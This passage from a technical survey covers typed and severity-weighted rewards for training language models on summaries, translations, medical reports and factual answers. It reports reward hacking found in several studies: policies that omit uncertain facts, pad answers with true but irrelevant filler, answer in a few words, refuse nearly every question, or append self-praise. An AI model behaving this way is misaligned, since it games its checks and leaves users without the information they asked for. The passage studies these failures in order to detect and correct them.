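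The last term compares how likely the policy and the starting model are to write token $a_t$ after the preceding text $s_t$. It penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model, which helps keep the text fluent. The strength of this penalty, $\beta$, was 0.3.

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses an extra model to predict how much reward is still to come at each point in the text. The policy learns from the advantage, which is roughly how much the actual reward exceeds that prediction. A penalty at the end of a sentence therefore also affects the words that led up to it.

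### What Summary A would earn

Suppose reward models of this kind that made no mistakes scored Summary A. The summary contains no commas or semicolons, so every sentence is also a single clause.

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the vote and the closure | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| the inspection | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| "The piers have cracks." | −1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| the medieval market | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
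| the cost of repairs | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.8** |

Deleting the first sentence, which contains the news, would raise the total to +1.0, and correcting both of its errors would raise it to +1.8. But correcting only the date would not change the total, because a sentence with one factual error gets the same −1 as a sentence with two. A policy that often gets only some of the facts in such sentences right would learn to omit the sentences before it learned to correct them.

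Only the completeness reward can discourage the deletion. Since its weight is 0.3, the completeness score would have to fall by about 0.67 to cancel the gain of 0.2. An ideal completeness model might well lower its score that much, but the real one was trained on labels that could miss the loss entirely. A program made these labels by matching each clause of an answer to the most similar source sentence, then comparing the matched sentences with those matched to a corrected answer. The newspaper item reports the vote and the cracks in one sentence, so Summary A's sentence about the inspection would match that source sentence even if the summary's opening sentence were deleted.

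Without severity levels, a wrong closure date, a wrong middle initial, and a true detail that is not in the passages all receive −1. Workers did grade missing information, but the reward did not use these grades. Of the source sentences they listed, 31% contained a missing answer, 42% major background and 27% minor background.

### What the training gained

The same group of workers evaluated answers to 200 new questions. The policy trained on typed errors made fewer relevance and factual errors than the one trained on overall preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. The preference-trained policy also made fewer factual errors than the starting model, but it produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text.

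Training with the typed rewards produced more factual and complete answers than fine-tuning on human-written answers to all the training questions, though writing those answers takes far longer than marking errors.

The workers preferred the overall quality of the typed version for 30.5% of questions and that of the preference-trained version for 24.5%. The difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be chance. The typed rewards clearly reduced the errors they targeted, but there is only weak evidence that readers liked the answers better.

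### How the weights set the length

Wu and colleagues then varied the relevance weight while keeping the other two fixed, and separately removed one reward model at a time. The percentages below come from their own reward models, so they measure how well the policy's answers scored on those models, not how people judged the answers.

| Setting | Mean length in words | Clauses without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
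|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevance weight 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| relevance weight 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| relevance weight 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |
| all three rewards | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| no relevance reward | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
| no factuality reward | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
| no completeness reward | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

The first three rows use test questions and the others use development questions, which explains why the second and fourth differ slightly.

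A true but irrelevant sentence gets 0.5 for being true and loses the relevance weight for each irrelevant clause. With one such clause, the net reward is +0.1 at a weight of 0.4, +0.2 at 0.3 and +0.3 at 0.2. With two, it is −0.3, −0.1 and +0.1. A lower relevance weight therefore rewards padding more, which helps explain the lengths. Without the relevance reward, any true sentence gets +0.5, and the policy copied long stretches of the passages into its answers.

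Copying also makes the factuality figures hard to interpret. Over 80% of the factual errors workers marked were in direct answers to the question, not in the background. Adding correct background can therefore raise the share of correct sentences without fixing the answer.

Without the factuality reward, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and invented details. When only the completeness reward was missing, it wrote short, mostly correct answers that lacked useful context. Changing a weight can therefore change the overall style of the answers, so developers should look at samples before they settle on a weight.

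The choice of measure also matters when there is only one reward. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several measures as rewards for X-ray reports. In that study, training on RadGraph-F1, which compares the medical findings in two reports, led to very short reports and improved no other measure.

Developers can also leave the balance between precision and recall to be chosen after training. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model with a setting that adjusts this balance for each report. A hospital that wants to avoid missed findings could then use a different setting from one that wants to avoid false alarms, without retraining the model.

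### Severity as a reward for each token

The simplest way to use severity in training is to reward each token according to the severity of the error it belongs to. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) did this with xCOMET's severity tags in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. A severity map assigned a number to each level, and every word in a marked span received its level's number.

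They tried five maps on English-to-French translation, all with the same model. The last column gives the average score from COMET22, an automatic evaluator of translations, where higher is better:

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary fine-tuning) | | | | | 86.01 |
| right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| usual MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
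| MQM weights reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| the researchers' own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| the researchers' own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Only the researchers' own map clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning. The usual MQM weights, which work well for ranking translation systems, did no better than training without reinforcement learning.

Ramos and colleagues attribute their map's success to the gradual steps between its values, and suggest that abrupt changes in the reward destabilize training. But the reversed version of the map has steps of the same sizes, and it didn't help. The successful map also has its largest gap between correct words and minor errors and its smallest between major and critical errors, the opposite of a normal severity scale. The results cover only one model and one language pair, so it is hard to tell which property mattered. It is safer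 to test weights chosen for scoring again before training on them.

Token rewards also penalize longer errors more heavily. In Summary A, the two major errors cover four words and the two minor ones with spans cover twelve. If each word counts as one token, the researchers' map would take 6 points from each word in a major error and 4 from each word in a minor one, relative to correct text. The total penalty would be 24 points for the two major errors (the wrong date and the wrong traffic) and 48 for the two minor ones (the repeated sentence and the market). Dividing each error's penalty by the length of its span would prevent this.

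The advantage of token rewards over a single reward per translation seems to grow with text length. Two professional translators rated 200 mostly short German translations from 0 to 100. One gave the model trained with token rewards an average of 66.9 and the model trained with a single reward 66.8, while the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. On a second set with longer texts, the token-reward model averaged 82.6, 2.3 points more than the single-reward model, and the gap was largest for the longest texts. This would make sense if the main problem is finding which words in a long text earned the score.

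Google has since used severity in this way to train a family of open translation models. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes token rewards from a version of AutoMQM, calculated with the usual MQM weights and added to rewards for the whole translation. Professional translators then marked errors in the output of the largest model and of Gemma 3, on which it was based. TranslateGemma had fewer penalty points in seven of ten language pairs and about the same in two. It did worse from Japanese to English, with 13.4 points against Gemma 3's 11.6. The error types showed that mistranslated names caused the increase, while other kinds of error decreased.

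TranslateGemma also learned from new example translations and four other rewards, so we can't tell how much the severity rewards contributed. It does show that the usual MQM weights can be part of a successful mixture. One possible reason is that Google rescaled the combined advantages in each batch, which limits the effect of a few large penalties.

### Typed errors against a single score

*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of detailed feedback on summaries. The researchers had Llama 3 70B judge summaries of news, meetings, medical papers and other texts. The model gave either one overall score, three scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, or three percentages calculated by checking individual sentences and key facts. The researchers averaged each set of three figures and used the results to pair better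 summaries with worse ones. They then trained Llama 3 8B on 92,000 pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

| Feedback used to form the pairs | Average quality, automatic | Average quality, human |
|---|---|---|
| none (no further training) | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| one overall score | 0.662 | 0.820 |
| three overall scores | 0.662 | 0.819 |
| checks of sentences and key facts | 0.735 | 0.879 |

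Splitting the score into three didn't help by itself, but checking sentences and key facts did, probably because the overall scores were too high to distinguish most of the summaries. Nearly all summaries from large language models scored highly, so the policy mostly learned from the pairs to prefer those summaries to ones from older systems.

Training used the detailed checks only to pick the better summary in each pair, and the policy received no information about where the errors were. Typed checks can therefore improve training even when they are reduced to a single comparison. But training needs to balance the three qualities. Training on conciseness alone raised conciseness from 0.450 to 0.892 but lowered completeness from 0.583 to 0.493.

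A 2026 experiment on long image descriptions compares typed, graded errors with an overall score more directly. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro compares the policy's description with a reference description and checks each difference against the image. It then gives each error a type and a severity. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2\, w_{\max} D}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the severity-weighted error totals for the policy's description and the reference, $D$ is the number of differences and $w_{\max}$ is the largest severity weight. A description with the same total as the reference scores one half.

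When the same judge gave a single score from 0 to 10 instead, the policy learned to write less. It invented fewer details but omitted more facts. On a separate test of descriptive detail, the starting model scored 69.5. Training on the single score lowered this to 67.9 when the judge could see a reference and 65.8 when it could not, while training on the typed reward raised it to 71.5.

The severity weights controlled the balance between the two kinds of error:

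| Weights for the three severity levels | Invented details per description | Missing facts per description |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The likely reason is that the judge graded missing facts as milder than false ones. In Summary A, for example, deleting the first sentence would replace two false details with omissions and add a third omission, the vote. If every error counts 1, the deletion raises the total penalty for these facts from 2 to 3. If a false detail counts 1.6 and an omission 1, the deletion lowers the penalty from 3.2 to 3. A severity weight can therefore act as a weight on error type, even if nobody intended it to.

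Gemini also produced the counts in the table, so the policy may have learned Gemini's particular standards. Three experts agreed with 87% of about 300 Gemini labels. GPT-5.2's counts correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for invented details but only 0.33 for missing facts, so the missing-fact figures are less certain.

### Merging the rewards or keeping them apart

A single reward can also account for two types of error, unsupported claims and omissions. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write notes from medical consultations. GPT-4o extracted claims from each note and each consultation. The reward was the F1 score, which combines the share of the note's claims that the consultation supported (precision) with the share of the consultation's claims that the note contained (recall). On test consultations,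 precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%.

F1 is low when either factual precision or the share of key facts conveyed is low, so it discourages deletion. With the first sentence split into four claims, Summary A has a factual precision of 62.5% and conveys 50% of the key facts, for an F1 of 0.56. Deleting that sentence raises precision to 75% but lowers the share of key facts to 33%, and F1 falls to 0.46. The merged reward gets this case right, unlike the separate clause and sentence rewards. It still doesn't record the location or severity of errors. Jhaveri and colleagues did not compare it with separate rewards.

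They also tried setting the reward to zero whenever F1 was below 0.6. The policy reached about the same quality after two passes through the data instead of three. But with this threshold, both versions of Summary A would score zero, so the policy would learn nothing from comparing them. Such a threshold suits a model that already exceeds it most of the time.

Separate rewards let developers give one kind of error more influence. *RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) does this for X-ray reports. One reward scores the conclusion of each report, adding a condition's weight if the policy reports the condition correctly and subtracting the same weight if the policy misses or invents it. Dangerous conditions have larger weights. Two other rewards cover general quality and whether the conclusion agrees with the findings above it.

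| Rewards used | Diagnostic F1 |
|---|---|
| general quality | 0.368 |
| general quality and consistency | 0.368 |
| general quality and weighted conditions | 0.359 |
| all three | 0.394 |

The full combination did best, but adding only the weighted conditions to general quality slightly lowered the score. The gain therefore depended on the consistency reward too, or was partly chance. No version weighted all conditions equally, so the results can't separate the effect of severity from that of rewarding correct conclusions.

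When rewards are on different scales, one can also outweigh the others. If completeness scores vary by 5 points between answers while factuality scores vary by 0.5, completeness will dominate regardless of the stated weights. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) deals with this by normalizing the rewards for length, writing quality and format separately before averaging them. Wu's team instead searched for weights that worked with the raw scores, so a new reward model could require a new search.

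### Where the reward lands

An experiment on toxic language by Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of placement. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using a program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. In one version, the policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity $P(y)$ of the whole text. In the other, each sentence $j$ received the amount by which it reduced toxicity:

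$$P(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - P(y_1, \dots, y_j)$$

These rewards sum to the toxicity before the first sentence minus the toxicity of the whole text, because the intermediate terms cancel. For any prompt, this differs from the single reward only by a constant, so the two versions favor the same texts. Yet sentence rewards cut the average toxicity of the worst of four outputs from 0.192 to 0.081, while the single reward cut it to 0.130. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each version, but reward placement probably explains much of the difference.

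*Text2Grad* (2025) trained a summarization model by turning written feedback on particular spans into token-level updates. Training converged 22% faster than with a single reward, and the model's summaries of Reddit posts were more similar to human-written ones, though similarity to a reference is a weak measure of errors.

Methods differ in which tokens receive a sentence's reward. Fine-Grained RLHF gives it to the last token. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which concerns factual questions, gives it to every token in the sentence, along with rewards for the whole response. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses one preference score instead of error marks. It divides the score among the sentences so that long ones don't dominate, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens by importance.

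The best evidence that each reward should be applied to its own set of tokens comes from experiments on database queries and software tool calls. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) estimates which tokens determine each reward and gives them more weight when applying that reward. When the researchers randomly shuffled the token weights within each response, the gain over their baseline disappeared. Using the same weights for every reward kept only part of the gain. The method made each training step take 10–20% longer.

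Even an omission can have a location. When a response lacked required quotation marks, the reward for that rule moved to the opening token, where the first mark should have been. An omission from a summary rarely has such an obvious location. "Buses are exempt" could follow the first sentence of Summary A or come at the end, so a completeness reward for the whole text is still a reasonable choice.

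## How failures move into error types that cost little

A policy can lower its penalty for factual errors by getting more facts right, by leaving out facts it might get wrong, or by adding true statements nobody asked for. The last two replace an error type that has a high severity weight with one that has a lower weight or that the scheme doesn't record.

### The price of leaving a fact out

Suppose a false claim costs $f$ penalty points, leaving out a needed fact costs $o$, and a correct statement costs nothing. Compared with leaving the fact out, a correct statement then gains $o$ points and a wrong one loses $f - o$. By the earlier rule for when a guess pays off, a model that is right with probability $p$ should state the fact when

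$$p > \frac{f-o}{f} = 1 - \frac{o}{f}.$$

With the common weights of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, and omissions graded as minor, stating a fact lowers the expected penalty only if the model is more than 80% likely to be right. Suppose a model has to report 100 facts like the closure date of Mill Lane bridge and has a 70% chance of getting each one right. Stating them all would produce about 30 false claims, for a penalty of about 150 points. Omitting them all would reduce the penalty to 100 and avoid the false claims, but the text would lose about 70 correct statements. If omissions carry no penalty, the threshold rises to 100%, and stating anything uncertain increases the expected penalty.

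A false date also leaves the reader without the true one, so some schemes charge for both errors. A wrong statement then costs $f + o$, and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{f}{f+o}.$$

If a false claim has a weight of 5, an omission has a weight of 1, and a false claim also counts as an omission, stating a fact has a lower expected penalty than leaving it out only when the probability of being right is above about 0.83. Without the double counting, the threshold is 0.8. Double counting therefore makes leaving the fact out slightly more attractive, even though it may look like a stricter policy on omissions. It also discourages wild guesses when the two errors have equal weight, because it raises the threshold from 0 to 0.5.

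The threshold shows which behavior earns the highest expected reward, but training may not produce that behavior. KnowRL, a method for short factual questions, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Declining earns more on average when $p$, the probability of answering correctly, is below 2/3. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated KnowRL's training with several settings. In four runs, the model ended up declining 97–100% of the time. A fifth run used the same reward but combined a preliminary stage of supervised training with a lower learning rate, and its model declined only about 0.2% of the time.

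### Why true filler pays

A reward for factual precision has no explicit charge for omissions, but it still sets a threshold for each new claim. One version is $F/(T+1)$, where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number. The extra 1 avoids division by zero. Adding a claim that is true with probability $p$ raises the expected reward when

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}.$$

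Adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of being true is higher than the current reward. Summary A has five supported claims out of eight, and its reward is 5/9, or 0.56. Adding a guess about the buses with a 50% chance of being right would lower the expected reward. Adding "Mill Lane bridge is a bridge" would raise the reward to 0.60, and adding ten equally safe statements instead would raise it to 0.79.

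The threshold also rises as the answer improves. If an answer has ten claims and all are true, another claim must be more than 91% likely to be true to raise the expected reward. Adding a useful fact that is 90% likely to be right would lower it, while adding a trivial truth would still raise it. This reward can therefore produce long answers as well as short ones, depending on how easily the policy finds safe claims to add.

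### Tasks that are unequally easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled a similar problem in employment in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where a worker divides attention among several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to focus on the skills tested. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more items, but of lower quality.

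In their model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. A fixed wage can even be better than paying for results. An employer can encourage a neglected task by rewarding it directly or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. In the formula $1 - o/f$, these correspond to raising $o$ and lowering $f$, both of which reduce the confidence that a model needs before stating a fact.

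*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the central result of *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which concerns people, to AI. False claims are easier to measure than completeness or relevance, because an evaluator can check what is on the page but has to judge what should be there. The result suggests that a developer who can't measure omissions should be cautious about raising the penalty for false claims. The analogy is imperfect, since the worker in the original analysis finds effort burdensome and a policy doesn't. For a policy, accuracy and completeness compete because it must either include or omit each uncertain fact.

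### Higher precision, less useful answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested this competition on long answers to factual questions. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples, then used reinforcement learning with up to three rewards. The precision reward was $F/(T+1)$. The detail reward, $\lambda \log(1+F)$, grew with the number of supported claims. The relevance reward added 0.1 if a language model preferred the answer to one from the original model.

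The table gives averages over six sets of questions. In the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer, so 50% means no overall preference.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
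| precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| all three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| all three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims and increased the number of supported ones, but GPT-4o picked the original model's answers more often than the trained model's. Adding the detail reward improved precision further, but GPT-4o picked the trained model's answers even less often. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding general facts with little bearing on the question. Such facts are nearly always true, so adding them raises both precision and detail.

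An answer from their early experiments shows this. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law, all of which counted in its favor.

The relevance reward solved much of the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points. It worked only while the detail reward was small. When $\lambda$ was 0.1, the answers had 88% more supported claims than the original model's and again lost most of the comparisons.

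No people evaluated the answers, so the last column depends on GPT-4o's preferences. The policy was trained against a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and not against GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o also rated general quality instead of relevance alone, so some of the comparisons may have been lost for reasons other than relevance.

### Five methods tested again

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Chen's method and four others, including KnowRL. They first rebuilt each one in its original setting, with some substitutions and smaller training budgets, and none reproduced its published results in full. They then trained all five on Llama 3.1 8B and gave them the same tests. The biography results show why precision is hard to interpret by itself:

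| Method | Supported claims per answer | Precision | Precision without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| no further training | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| Chen's method | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies averaged only three words, compared with 274 for the original model. A developer who looked only at precision would have chosen FAITH. The reward was probably not the main cause of the short biographies, since the answers were already that short after the supervised stage, which had trained the model on short answers to quiz questions.

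The other methods had the opposite problem. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model trained with Chen's method replied that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and soil, and named some famous designers. This answer received a precision reward of 0.93. The run that produced it had omitted the relevance reward, but restoring that reward in a second run made no measurable difference. The relevance reward can add at most 0.1, so losing it would hardly matter.

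Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on other factual questions, for every method that wrote long answers. These figures are upper limits because the automatic filter also removed relevant claims. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims and, where they agreed, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

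On biographies, the filter also lowered precision by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 points for Chen's method. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from Chen's method, at the low end of the range for methods that produced long ones. So the study shows that filler earns credit under the reward, but not that this training run added any.

Chen's original study reported an average gain of 23.1 points in precision and 23% more supported claims. In the rerun, precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on the other questions, and the number of supported claims fell. More limited training may explain the difference. The rerun had only 11% as many training steps and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The reward barely rose during training, so the policy had probably learned little from it.

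The shared tests also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and Amatya and colleagues trained each method once. Their failure to find gains is therefore weak evidence that the methods would not help with a full budget. The two studies agree that counting supported claims is not enough, but the evidence for Chen's relevance reward still comes from automatic judges.

### Short answers and refusals

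Other models avoided factual errors by writing less. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained two small models on questions that call for short or long answers. A long answer earned 1 point if the evidence supported every claim in it and 0 otherwise. A language model could deduct up to 0.2 points if the answer gave too little information.

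That deduction was too small to prevent short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 14 claims has a 49% chance of earning the point, while one with five claims has a 77% chance. Even if the shorter answer lost the full 0.2 and the longer one lost nothing, the shorter one would still score higher on average (0.57 against 0.49).

The models became more accurate, but their answers contained fewer claims. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct gives the average number of true claims per answer, and the remaining claims are false. The figures here are for the version the researchers adopted, which also checked a summary of the model's reasoning.

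| Model and task | True claims, before → after | False claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, questions about a document | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about a document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| MiMo-7B, other factual questions | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, other factual questions | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

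On questions about a document, the models made three to four fewer true claims for every false claim they avoided. Some of the lost true claims may have been unnecessary, but the counts can't show which. After training, Qwen's biographies contained more true claims and far fewer false ones, although the trained models refused roughly 30% of the biography requests.

The researchers call the brief answers reward hacking and tried two other ways to prevent them. One rewarded an answer if a judge rated it more informative than the original model's answer. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge penalized false claims in the longer originals despite instructions to ignore accuracy. The other compared the number of claims in an answer with the number in the original model's answer. This made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tasks, because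 a false claim counted as much as a true one.

### Charging for the neglected type

The most direct remedy is to record the neglected error and give it a cost. In a follow-up by an overlapping team, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, wrote a checklist of required and optional points for each question. They then trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
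|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Each reward used alone improved its own measure and worsened the other. The mixture improved both, but it raised support less than a third as much as the support reward did alone. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed the same pattern. Language models wrote the checklists for both training and testing, so the coverage figures may favor policies trained on such lists.

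The mixture gives an answer 0.5 points if it has no unsupported sentences, 0.4 times its checklist coverage, and 0.1 points if it wins a comparison. An answer loses the 0.5 points for its first unsupported sentence, and later ones carry no further penalty. A penalty for each false claim would avoid this.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar conflict with Qwen2.5-14B. On one set of questions, training only for truthfulness raised precision from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. Combining truthfulness with a checklist gave 55.2% precision and 68.1% recall. To build the checklist, the researchers sampled eight of the model's answers per question, extracted the claims and kept the important ones that Wikipedia supported. This method takes few resources and doesn't require the model to state facts it has never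 learned. However, if none of the eight answers to a question about Mill Lane bridge mentioned the buses, the model would still incur no penalty for leaving them out.

Comparing each answer with a reference answer can catch faults that are not on any checklist. This worked in Chen's experiments but did little to make answers more informative in the December 2025 study. The result depends on whether the reference answer is good enough to expose the neglected error and whether the judge notices it.

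Training pairs can also be matched for length, so that a shorter answer isn't preferred merely because it has fewer errors. In an experiment with DPO, Chen and colleagues used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most about 10%. The trained model's answers had slightly more supported claims than the original model's (25.7 against 23.5), and precision rose to 67.8%, but the trained model's answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. Matching lengths seems to have stopped the answers from getting shorter without keeping them useful.

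Filler needs a different check. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a test that removes trivially true sentences by checking each one against the question alone. The test would probably remove "Garden designers design gardens" because it adds nothing to a question about a garden designer. It could keep a fact about another designer, since the question doesn't contain that fact, so the test can't replace a judgment of relevance. Copying from the sources is another easy way to raise a faithfulness score, and it needs its own check.

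A reward added to fix one error can also encourage another. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an attempt to protect quality by rewarding answers to which the original model assigned high probability. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it earned this reward, and the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens while the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Developers should test a remedy for new errors as well as for the one it was meant to fix.

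### Telling a shift from an improvement

The clearest evidence comes from following the same key facts before and after training. Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of bridge closures, each of which should give the closure date. Two training methods could have these results:

| | Correct date | Wrong date | No date | Precision for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
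| method 1 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 89% |
| method 2 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 94% |

Both methods reduce the number of wrong dates by 25 and greatly improve precision. Method 1 does this mostly by omitting dates, and method 2 mostly by correcting them. Developers can also compare the results for each summary to count how many wrong dates were corrected, how many were omitted, and how many correct dates were omitted with them.

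A shift can still be worthwhile. If a haulier gives a wrong date a weight of 5 points and a missing date a weight of 1, the total falls from 150 to 80 under method 1 and to 35 under method 2. If a missing date has a weight of 2.5, method 1 raises the total to 162.5, which is worse than no training. The weights in this check should come from the reader's needs, because using the training weights would only confirm that the policy had optimized them.

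Counts are safer than percentages because a percentage can rise when its denominator shrinks. Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL's released model answered two of 500 short questions correctly, down from nine. Measured accuracy still rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because it excluded refusals, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0% of the questions.

Developers should also track errors that carry no reward, including some that were rare before training. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked one such error in creative writing, where models had learned to append explanations of how well they had met the request. These explanations made up 22% of the average response with an ordinary reward model and 4% with a method that compared pairs of responses. Annotators using a typology that listed only faults in the story itself would have missed the difference.

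A separate evaluator can reveal a shift that the training reward does not show. The model with the long explanations scored 8.87 on a public writing test, and the other model scored 8.29. The researchers' separately trained evaluator, which agreed well with human ratings, reversed that ranking, with 2.83 for the first model and 3.84 for the other. Some of the first model's responses had become unreadable, so the public test was clearly measuring the wrong things.

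Win rates also need checking, because they don't always track accuracy. In Li's experiments, training on the checklist alone won 95.0% of comparisons on one set of questions, although precision fell slightly, from 68.5% to 67.2%. On the same questions, truthfulness training alone raised precision to 79.3% and slightly raised recall, but won only 36.8% of comparisons. That recall measure counts supported claims up to a target number, regardless of whether they are the ones the answer needs. A judge may also prefer longer answers. People should therefore check a sample of answers separately for accuracy, missing facts and relevance, without knowing which model wrote each one.

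To test whether training did more than make a model omit uncertain claims, developers can delete the lowest-confidence claims from the original model's answers until they have as many claims as the trained model's answers. If the two sets of answers then have similar precision and cover the same key facts, training added little beyond what deletion can achieve.
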